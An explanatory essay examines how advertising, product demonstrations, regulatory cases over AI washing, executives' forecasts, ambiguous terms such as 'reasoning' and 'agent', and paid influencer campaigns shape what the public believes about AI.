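# How Marketing, Influencers and Popular Writing Shape What the Public Believes About AI

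## What does it mean to be confidently misinformed about AI?

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) means what people outside the field believe about how AI systems work, what they can do and what dangers they bring. Few people form these beliefs by reading research. Most get them from advertising, company announcements, news reports, popular books, online personalities (some paid by companies) and their own use of AI products. The product they know best is the chatbot, which is built on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text.

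Critics say these messages leave people confidently misinformed, meaning wrong about AI and sure that they are right. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) make a version of this charge in *LLMs in the Real World*, arguing that most buyers of language technology have little except promotional material to go on. Their example is an emergency call centre in Ohio that had adopted an automatic translator for text messages, advertised as working in 55 languages. Residents in a promotional video repeated the press release's assurance that they could now text 911 in their native language. When two native speakers tried the system, it could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, though local Nepali speakers text almost entirely in Latin letters. It was also built for formal Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages.

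In this case, a sales claim reached people who could not check it. Nobody asked them what they believed or how sure they were, so the case is not evidence that they were confidently misinformed.

### Wrong, or only guessing

For decades, political scientists mostly took a wrong answer to a factual question as a sign that the respondent lacked information. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) objected in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* that this lumps together two kinds of people. The uninformed have no belief on the matter or know that they are guessing, while the misinformed firmly hold a false belief. This definition of "misinformed" includes confidence, but separating error from confidence is more useful because researchers can then measure each on its own. In that case, "misinformed" means holding a false belief, and "confidently misinformed" means also being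 sure of it.

False beliefs that many people share push public opinion in one direction, whereas uninformed people's guesses vary and tend to cancel out in a large population. People who are sure of a false belief also have less reason to listen to a correction.

Kuklinski and colleagues tested their idea on welfare, in a telephone survey of 1,160 Illinois residents. Interviewers gave about 300 of them a multiple-choice quiz on six facts, such as the share of the federal budget that went to welfare, and asked after each answer how confident they were. Depending on the question, between two-thirds and 90% chose a wrong answer, and only 3% got more than half the facts right. Yet on every question a majority said they were very or fairly confident, and the worst answers usually came with the most confidence. For example, 47% of people who correctly put the share of American families on welfare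 at 7% were confident, compared with 74% of those who put it at 25%. The budget question was the exception, with slightly more confidence among people who answered correctly. The researchers left "don't know" answers out of the accuracy figures, which therefore omit the people who most openly lacked a belief.

Another group of about 300 heard the six correct facts from the interviewer, but their views on cutting welfare were no different from those of people who had heard nothing. A blunter correction did have an effect in a smaller study with students. When the researchers told students the true budget figure right after each had estimated it, the estimates no longer predicted the students' views.

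Beliefs about AI vary in confidence as well as accuracy. One false belief, for example, is that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. This was the most common reply when pollsters asked Americans in August 2025 what an AI system does with a question, according to the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026). A person might be sure this belief is true, think it is probably true, reject it, or have no opinion.

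| | Not sure | Sure |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes the chatbot composes its answer** | Right, but easily talked out of it | Informed |
| **Believes the chatbot looks the answer up** | Misinformed: leans towards "database" but would not be surprised to hear otherwise | Confidently misinformed: trusts a date or a reference because it "must be on record" |
| **Has no belief** | Uninformed: ticks "database" because the form requires a tick | Does not arise |

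If researchers record only which answer people tick, the three people who choose "database" look identical. Lindgren, Damstra and colleagues reviewed this literature and found that researchers broadly agree that the uninformed and the misinformed are different groups, but have had much less success telling them apart. Researchers have sometimes used the same survey measure to identify the uninformed and sometimes to identify the misinformed.

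Surveys that ask people how confident they are in their answers usually find fewer who are misinformed. Pasek, Sood and Krosnick (2015), in *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?*, surveyed Americans about the 2010 health insurance law and found that confident wrong answers were far less common than wrong answers overall. *Misinformed?*, a Duke University dissertation on political beliefs, finds that false beliefs reported in surveys are four times more likely to be uncertain guesses than firm convictions.

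People who claim to be certain may be less sure than they say. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked the same people the same questions twice. Those who had been 100% certain of a correct answer still gave it a probability of about 95% on average, while those who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer dropped to about 75%. Answers were similarly unstable for falsehoods that nobody promotes, such as the idea that electrons are larger than atoms. Graham calls such answers "miseducated" guesses, meaning inferences that people make on the spot from things they half know. The database belief is a plausible candidate, since anyone who has used search engines for years could easily draw the analogy. Graham's result counts against calling false beliefs unshakeable, but someone who thinks a false claim is 75% likely to be true may well act on it, so the errors can still do harm.

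### How a chatbot produces an answer

Nobody can mark the database belief wrong without knowing what happens instead.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training program compares this with the real next word, "had", and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it gives "had" a higher probability next time. It then does the same with "Mary had", and continues through an enormous number of websites, books and forum discussions. (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The result is a very large set of numbers that reflect patterns in the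 text, including many facts, but no table of questions and answers.

At this stage the model makes a poor assistant. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which might continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the line came from an exam paper. So developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also have people choose the better of two responses, train a second model to score text the way those people would, and use the scores to train the chatbot to give answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, they can reward answers for being correct rather than for being liked. Because of this further training, CSET points out, "predicts the next word" is an incomplete description of the models that most people use.

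When somebody types a question, the model calculates probabilities for the next token, adds one of the likelier tokens to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, traced the computations inside one of its models as it wrote a rhyming couplet. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model had candidate rhymes for "grab it" active before it began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent improvement in mathematics, coding and science to this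 technique.

Developers may connect a model to web search, a memory or other software. When search is on, the system fetches pages and the model uses their text to write its answer. The belief that AI looks up its answers in a database is then partly true, because the system has looked something up. But the model still composes the answer, so it can misreport what a page says or repeat the page's errors.

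### Repeating the phrase and knowing when to doubt

Vocabulary familiarity means recognising or using the terms, whether or not one can say what they refer to. Someone who has only this can repeat "it predicts the next word" without being able to apply it. Structural understanding requires knowing how a system produces its output well enough to predict where it will succeed and fail.

When a chatbot answers without search, the title of a little-known academic's dissertation needs checking more than the capital of France does. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own dissertation, and all three gave plausible but wrong titles. One model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

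How often a model gets a fact wrong depends on how often the fact appears in the training text and whether it follows a pattern. A model can learn spelling in general because spelling follows patterns, but it can only learn birthdays one by one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it generates text is at least roughly twice its error rate at the simpler job of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. When facts follow no pattern, a model can hardly do that sorting unless the training text repeats them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

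A chatbot's confident tone is a poor guide to whether it is right. Models do sometimes answer "I don't know", and Anthropic found that declining was the default in the Claude model it studied. A sense of familiarity switched that default off, which caused trouble when a name was familiar but the model had no facts about it. Kalai and colleagues add that most of the tests developers use to measure progress give a point for a right answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, which rewards guessing. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

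None of this follows from the phrase about the next word. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that writing word by word causes the errors, because their result holds for any model fit to the patterns of language, however it produces text. The phrase can also lead people to underestimate chatbots, if they take it to mean that a chatbot cannot plan a line of verse or solve a hard problem.

### Error, confidence and cause

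To say that marketing and commentary have left people confidently misinformed about AI is to claim that people hold false beliefs about it, that they are sure of those beliefs, and that marketing or commentary caused this. Each claim needs separate evidence. A poll in which half the respondents wrongly pick "database" is evidence only of false belief, and imperfect evidence, since some of them will have guessed.

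Cause is the hardest to establish, because people can become misinformed without anyone misleading them. Kuklinski and colleagues describe how people fill gaps in their knowledge with inferences from what they already remember, and afterwards cannot tell those inferences from facts they learned. A person who moves from a search engine to a chatbot and sees the same empty text box could conclude, without seeing any advertisement, that the chatbot also looks up answers in a database. But Pasek, Sood and Krosnick found that confident errors about the health law were most common on the points where prominent people kept making false claims. One would expect this pattern if the claims caused the errors, but also if politicians repeat whatever the public already half believes.

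An experiment can separate these possibilities. Researchers show a message to a randomly chosen half of their participants, then compare the beliefs and confidence of the two halves. A positive result shows that the message can have the effect, but not how much of the public's error comes from such messages amid everything else people see and hear.

### Questions with no fixed answer

Researchers can score a belief as right or wrong only if the answer is known, and some of the most heated questions about AI have no known answer. If one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 30%, no fact available today shows which of them is mistaken. Waiting wouldn't settle it either, since a 30% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.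 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on risks from future capabilities as consisting of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Being frightened or relaxed about AI therefore doesn't by itself make someone misinformed. Researchers can score related claims, such as whether a particular system did a particular thing, or whether most experts hold the view that someone attributes to them. Whether a model "understands" anything is also disputed, and CSET notes that experts disagree fiercely about the word.

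Claims about what AI can do are easier to check, but the right answer changes over time. The same safety report, written by more than 100 experts and published in February 2026, lists tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform, including solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. On 21 November, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted it. By the following Monday, Euronews had covered the proof for a general audience in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

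A careful reader who learned the experts' list in February and still trusts it in December is now wrong, perhaps confidently, even though advertising played no part. Someone who claimed in February that AI could already make such discoveries was wrong according to the same list, but would be right to say so now. Researchers therefore have to judge each answer by what was true when they asked the question, and readers of old polls have to do the same.

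## What do AI companies tell the public, and how much of it has been found false?

AI companies address the public through advertisements, product demonstrations, product names, executives' forecasts, online creators they pay and lessons they fund. Checking these messages means comparing what a company claimed with what was true at the time, but often the message contains no claim definite enough to check.

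### What the advertising money buys

Companies spent $5.6 million on advertising AI products in the first half of 2023 and more than $107 million in the first half of 2024, according to Digiday's *From the Super Bowl to the Olympics, AI companies are spending more* (2024). IBM, Microsoft and GoDaddy spent almost half of the 2024 total. Chatbot makers have since become heavy advertisers too. The market research company Sensor Tower estimates that AI brands spent $424 million on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, as reported in Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* (2026).

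Marketing Brew (2026) also published figures for "linear" television, which means scheduled programmes rather than streaming:

| Company | All of 2025 | 1 January to 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (AI products) | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |

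The five companies spent $266 million on television advertising in less than four months, two-thirds of their total for all of 2025. They may not keep up that pace, because the period includes the Super Bowl, where a 30-second slot cost about $8 million. AdImpact's *Most Streamed Super Bowl Ever* counts 12 AI-related national commercials during the game, 140% more than the year before. Marketing Edge's *Why AI companies spend millions to earn trust* (2026) puts digital advertising in 2025 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity at $426 million, more than they spent on television.

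Many ads about AI come from companies that don't develop AI models. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) estimates that advertisers of every kind spent $1.3 billion on AI-themed digital ads in the United States between January and May 2026, up 48% on the year before. Spending on health and wellness ads that mention AI rose 165%. More than 200,000 phone apps now mention AI in their descriptions.

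The best-known ads contain few factual claims. Google's Super Bowl commercial showed a mother and son using its Gemini chatbot to picture their new home, while OpenAI and Meta presented AI as a tool for builders and athletes. In 2025 Anthropic put up billboards around San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama". Many people took the second as a dig at OpenAI, whose board had briefly ousted its chief executive in 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told Marketing Brew that AI companies were on an "ad blitz to build trust" because people's feelings about AI become more mixed as they learn more about it. Appeals to trust are hard to prove false, but alongside its Super Bowl campaign Anthropic also made a promise that is easier to check, pledging not to show ads inside Claude.

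How much a company spends on advertising is a poor guide to how well it persuades people. Marketing Brew described consumers' reaction to the AI commercials at the Super Bowl as "sharply negative".

### Demonstrations, names and lessons

Viewers have more reason to treat a demonstration as evidence, since it appears to show the product working. In December 2023 Google released a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person draw a duck and talk aloud about the drawing as it took shape. Google's staff had actually given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage. Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the live conversation had never happened. Viewers who believed the video were wrong about Gemini in 2023, but about a year later companies were selling chatbots that could talk about live video from a phone's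 camera.

Companies can also make claims through product names. Microsoft calls its assistant Copilot, and for years Tesla called its driver-assistance software Autopilot. Some critics object to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that it was a marketing term from the beginning. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. They needed a label that would tie together several unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from the rival field of cybernetics.

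Bender, a linguist, argues that the label "AI" is still part of the sales pitch. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text. People who hear one name for all of these may imagine a single technology that can learn anything, when they are separate programs with different purposes. That description fits chess programs and face-matching software, but it is out of date for the leading chatbots, since a single model can now translate, write software, describe photographs and prove theorems.

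AI companies also pay for teacher training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a US union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with pledges of $23 million from Microsoft ($12.5 million), OpenAI ($10 million, partly in technical resources) and Anthropic ($500,000 for the first year). The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, about a tenth of the US total. The union says educators will lead the work. Company funding doesn't make the lessons false, and good training could give teachers the structural understanding that advertising leaves out. But the funders benefit more from teachers learning how to use a chatbot than when to avoid one, and pupils may never learn who paid for the training.

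### Four claims that regulators examined

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about whether a product uses AI or what its AI can do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, announced its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. In one, Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had told clients that its AI learned from their personal data, such as their spending and social media activity, to pick companies that were about to succeed. The SEC found that Delphia could not do this. Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings, and a second adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 over its own claims.

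The alleged deception at the shopping app Nate was more elaborate. Albert Saniger founded the company around 2018 and launched the app in July 2020, promising customers an AI-powered "universal shopping cart" that would complete their purchases from online shops. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed purchases by hand while users believed the process was automated. Morris (2025) reports in Fortune that people in Romania also handled orders. Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI* notes that the indictment put the app's automation rate at "effectively zero".

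Prosecutors say Saniger hid this from investors and most of the staff. He allegedly told employees to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the internal page that showed it, and said the figures were a trade secret. As the 2021 holiday season approached, he allegedly had engineers build "bots", although he had repeatedly said Nate did not use them. Digital Money Box's *Feds, SEC charge app maker with fraud* reports that in April 2025 the Justice Department charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil case. An indictment is an accusation, so the Nate case alone does not establish that the claims were false.

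Presto has faced the same accusation as Nate. It sold restaurants a system that it said used AI to take drive-through orders, but Bloomberg reported in 2023 that outsourced workers handled 70% of those orders, according to *Former CEO charged with fraud for faking AI*.

DoNotPay sold consumers a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against the company. DoNotPay's software did produce legal documents, but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its output. Because the case was about this lack of evidence, the FTC did not have to prove that the documents were bad. In the settlement, which the FTC made final in early 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay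 $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a lawyer without evidence.

Tesla sold driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", though a person had to supervise the car at all times. California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case over these names in 2022. An administrative law judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the ruling in December 2025, but put the penalty on hold to give Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

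Tesla responded publicly that no customer had come forward to complain. The department could win without a customer complaint, because the law forbids misleading advertising whether or not anyone proves that a particular buyer believed it. The ruling is therefore not evidence of what Tesla drivers thought their cars could do. The Delphia and Nate cases also provide little evidence of public belief, since they were largely about what the companies told clients or investors.

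Regulators' cases also cannot show how much of what AI companies say is false. Researchers would need to check a random sample of claims to estimate that, but regulators choose cases they think they can win. They need a statement specific enough to disprove and access to the facts inside the company. US law generally treats vague boasts, such as "AI that you can trust", as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. It also protects many forecasts to investors if the company labels them as forecasts and warns that results may differ. As a result, a few companies have been penalized for specific claims about existing products, while most AI promotion has never faced a legal test.

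### Two forecasts

Journalists often report executives' forecasts as news, which gives companies free publicity. Bold forecasts are older than today's industry. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes a 1958 New York Times report on a computer that the US Navy expected to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious of its own existence.

In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, told investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. At the end of 2020 Tesla had none. It began offering paid rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using a small number of cars with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Musk had named both a quantity and a date, so the forecast was clearly wrong. But Tesla sought more money from investors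 less than two weeks after he made it, and they had to decide whether to invest long before anyone could check it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more accurate prediction. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". This was bolder than it may look now, since the *International AI Safety Report* still listed such insights as beyond AI in February 2026. That November, a competitor's model working with a human mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis. This bore Altman out, since he had not said whose system it would be or that it would work alone.

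Altman's forecast was also easier to meet than Musk's. It didn't define "novel insight", so a sympathetic judge might have accepted a far smaller result. Two examples are too few to show how often executives are right, but anyone who dismissed every executive's forecast because Musk was wrong about robotaxis would have been wrong about Altman's.

### Words with two meanings

Some promotion is hard to call false because its key words have both a narrow technical definition and a richer everyday meaning. The audience hears the everyday meaning, and if anyone objects, the speaker can fall back on the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

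"Reasoning" is one of their main examples. The word ordinarily means thinking a problem through, but in the technical literature it often means that a model writes out intermediate text before its final answer. The researchers who popularised this method, called "chain of thought", wrote that they were leaving open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". Yet the title of their paper says, without quotation marks, that the method "elicits reasoning". Developers then adopted the word in reports on their own models. A reader who sees only the title or a product announcement does not see the caveat.

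"Agent" works in a similar way. Philosophers use it for a being that has goals, deliberates and may bear moral responsibility. In computing, an agent can be as simple as a program that turns inputs into actions. LaCroix and colleagues describe today's AI agents as a loop in which a language model generates text, other software reads it and runs any tools it calls for, and the results go back to the model, until some condition ends the loop. Google tells customers that agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory" and have some autonomy to make decisions, which is closer to the everyday sense. The difference matters when something goes wrong. A headline about who is to blame for AI agents' mistakes presents the software as a possible culprit, which takes attention away from the company that built or deployed it.

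LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that everyone who uses these words intends to mislead. A company may gain from the ambiguity even if its staff sincerely believe that their model reasons, because journalists, investors and customers read the same word differently. This makes the argument fairer to individuals but harder to test. If intent is irrelevant, almost any technical term borrowed from everyday speech could count as misleading, including "memory" for computer storage. A term's harm would depend on whether people draw false conclusions from it. The paper offers a philosophical analysis of terms and headlines, but settling that question would require measuring what readers believe.

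The argument also seems to depend on the narrow meaning being the more accurate one. The description of an "agent" as a loop is correct, but someone who knows only that description could badly underestimate what the loop can do. The same is true of "reasoning". Writing out intermediate steps improves a model's results, so a customer who expects a "reasoning" model to do well on hard problems will often be right. The customer may be wrong to assume that the model also has common sense or can recognize when a problem is too hard for it.

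Tesla's "Autopilot" fits the pattern well, though it is a product name and not a research term. The name was defensible in the aviation sense, because an aircraft's autopilot holds a course while the pilots remain in charge. But a car buyer could easily think it meant that the car drives itself. The California ruling shows that a defensible technical meaning does not always protect a company.

### Are warnings a form of promotion?

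AI companies also tell the public that their technology could be catastrophic. Some critics regard this as advertising in disguise, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. They often use the word "criti-hype", from a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology.

Vinsel mostly criticised outsiders, such as academics, journalists and film-makers, for accepting companies' inflated claims and presenting them as threats rather than benefits. One example was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former technology workers say social media can control its users' behaviour. Critics who say this repeat the platforms' sales pitch to advertisers, and may overlook duller but real problems. Later writers extended this criticism to the AI companies' own warnings.

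In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive text. News outlets described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The company's caution may well have been sincere, but it probably brought GPT-2 more attention than a routine release would have.

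Defenders of the warnings reply that people with no AI products to sell give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That year he and another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. The agreement of independent scientists is good evidence that the warnings are more than a sales technique. But independent critics can also accept exaggerated claims, which was Vinsel's original point. To tell whether they have, one has to ask what evidence each warning rests on and whether anyone outside the companies has checked it. LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes unclear whether researchers who warn of an existential threat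 are exaggerating or believe what they say.

Defenders also argue that companies have acted on their warnings even when it hurt their business. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and says it withheld the model over safety concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market.

If danger sold AI, companies would probably emphasise it when asking for money. The television commercials described above offer home design and help for athletes. Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells shares to the public, is a better test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mowshowitz has long argued that the dangers are grave and may be quick to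 notice understatement. Even so, the reading counts against the simplest version of the criti-hype charge. A narrower version survives, because the company still promotes the power of its technology to investors by presenting AI that helps to build better AI as the core of its business plan.

A reputation for caution may be worth money. In February 2026 OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that led to calls for a boycott, and Sensor Tower recorded a jump in ChatGPT uninstalls, according to Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026). Between December and May, Claude's share of the US market for AI assistants rose from 5% to almost 14%. But Anthropic also spent nearly 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier, so the figures can't show how much of that growth came from trust and how much from advertising.

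## Who pays influencers to talk about AI, and what do they and celebrities say?

Many people hear about AI from someone they already follow, such as a science presenter on YouTube, a careers adviser on TikTok or a parent who films family life for Instagram. Technology companies pay some of these creators to demonstrate products, political groups pay some to argue for a policy, and nonprofits pay some to warn that AI could escape human control. Others, including most of the celebrities who speak about AI, seem to be giving their own opinions without being paid.

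A viewer can test a product demonstration by trying the product. It is harder to test a political message, which mixes facts with a view of what governments should do, or a warning, which usually includes a forecast. No sponsor chooses the subject of an unpaid opinion, though it may be no better informed than a paid one.

### Paid demonstrations

In February 2026, CNBC reported that Google and Microsoft had paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months. Other AI brands pay up to $100,000 per post for shorter campaigns, according to *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). Some creators also get travel, event invitations and early access to tools. Sponsors usually want a demonstration, such as a creator debugging a program with a coding assistant or using a chatbot to speed up research.

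The top figures come from one unnamed person familiar with the deals, as Plunkett notes in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*. Creators who spoke to CNBC under their own names mentioned much smaller sums. Megan Lieu, who makes business videos and whose biggest sponsorship came from Anthropic, put her largest contracts at around $30,000. Even a large audience doesn't guarantee a six-figure offer. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, was offered $20,000 to promote an image generator. He turned it down, saying he could not support something that would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

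An honest demonstration shows viewers that the tool can do the task at least once. But the creator chooses the task, can repeat it until it works and can cut the failures. Viewers therefore don't learn how often to expect success, which they would need to know for structural understanding.

### Build American AI

The best-documented political sponsor is Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the nonprofit's plans to spend at least $10 million on advertisements within months, mainly to argue that the federal government should regulate AI instead of the states. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the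 group had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign in support of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million by February 2026. Its backers include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Build American AI does not have to name its own donors.

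WIRED reported in May 2026 that Build American AI was also paying influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases of the campaign. In the first, creators praised American AI in ordinary lifestyle posts about family routines or getting organised. In the second, marketing agencies asked them to present China as a danger to American jobs, data privacy and national security. In the suggested scripts, creators made these points while cooking or looking after children.

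The newsletter *The Influence Machine* adds that in April 2026 an agency called SM4 began offering $5,000 per video, seeking women who made lifestyle and family content and had left-leaning followers. One sample script ended with the creator declaring support for "Team USA" in the AI race. Some creators accepted, while others disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their family videos political.

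Little in these scripts is clearly false. China does compete with the United States in AI, and a warning that Americans could one day lose their jobs because of China is too vague to call true or false. Any deception was about the source of the message. A follower would have taken the video for one mother's opinion, but an organisation with an interest in AI regulation had supplied the subject and perhaps the words.

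Build American AI has also paid to find supporters. In early 2026 it said it had 500,000. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* traced most of them to Google and Meta advertisements that asked people to help the US AI industry "beat China" by giving their contact details. The advertisements cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or a little over a dollar per supporter. People who signed up may well have agreed with the message, but a list built this way is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

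### The Midas Project's investigation

A larger and less certain case comes from Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by Philip Dowdell that the Midas Project published in November 2026. The investigation concludes that more than 80 influencers on X "likely" took money over more than a year to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The Midas Project is a nonprofit that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies, so it is not neutral.

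Dowdell counted at least two dozen AI campaigns, each built around a single web page. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke", and that the Trump administration was right about AI chips, including its decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. One post had an advertising label and mentioned Build American AI, but most had no sign of a sponsor.

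The links suggest that creators were paid. They usually went through an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article, and carried a code for the creator and the campaign so clicks could be counted. Many of the final addresses also contained the tag "urban_legend". Urban Legend is an influencer marketing company that WIRED investigated in 2022. Under its terms, in a copy archived in December 2023, creators earn a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. One singer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to Urban Legend.

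This is good evidence that Urban Legend tracked the clicks, and its terms make payment the obvious explanation. The links don't show how much anyone earned from a particular post or who hired Urban Legend. Someone other than Nvidia could have commissioned a campaign that helps Nvidia. Urban Legend, which runs campaigns on many subjects besides AI, declined to comment.

Some of the articles may have been advertisements themselves. Trending Politics, a news site, had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Another site, Upward News, sells advertisements as editorials. It ran an unsigned piece praising the Nvidia sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours. A reader could therefore follow a paid post to a paid article and mistake them for two independent opinions.

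An earlier Model Republic report, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, describes a burst of similar posts in January 2026. They attacked a bill that would have had Congress review exports of advanced chips much as it reviews arms sales. The similarity suggests a shared source, but people also copy each other's arguments without being paid. The evidence in the November case is much stronger because it includes tracking links.

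TechRadar's coverage of the investigation dropped Dowdell's caution. Its headline, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026), treated the payments as established. Its summary also described all 80 or so influencers as promoting chip exports to China, although Dowdell's total includes people who shared articles on other AI topics.

### Money for warnings

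Nonprofits that worry about AI also pay creators, and they are fairly open about why. ControlAI is a British group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established channel got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, YouTuber and author Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million. These figures come from *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

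The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, had funded 30 creator projects by then and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A single deal at the top of CNBC's range would use up six months of that budget. FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* offers money for explainer videos, podcasts, newsletters and daily AI news on TikTok. Since September 2026 it has prioritised content about companies' efforts to replace workers, harmful incidents and how people might lose control of AI. Applicants can still write their own scripts, but they know which conclusions FLI hopes to see.

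A training scheme called the Frame Fellowship brought creators to the San Francisco Bay Area for eight weeks in early 2026. Its advertisement for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production. In return, 60% of what the fellows published during those weeks had to be about AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe. On Manifund, a site where donors back small projects, a fellow's appeal for living costs lists ControlAI among the scheme's partners. The head of the fellowship also proposed something closer to ordinary influencer marketing in another Manifund appeal, which seeks $55,000 for about 275 videos from 100 creators, or $200 per video, and projects 11 to 14 million views.

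Some channels that specialise in AI risk have cost far more. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, gathered cost figures from grant records and the creators, and included a value for unpaid time.

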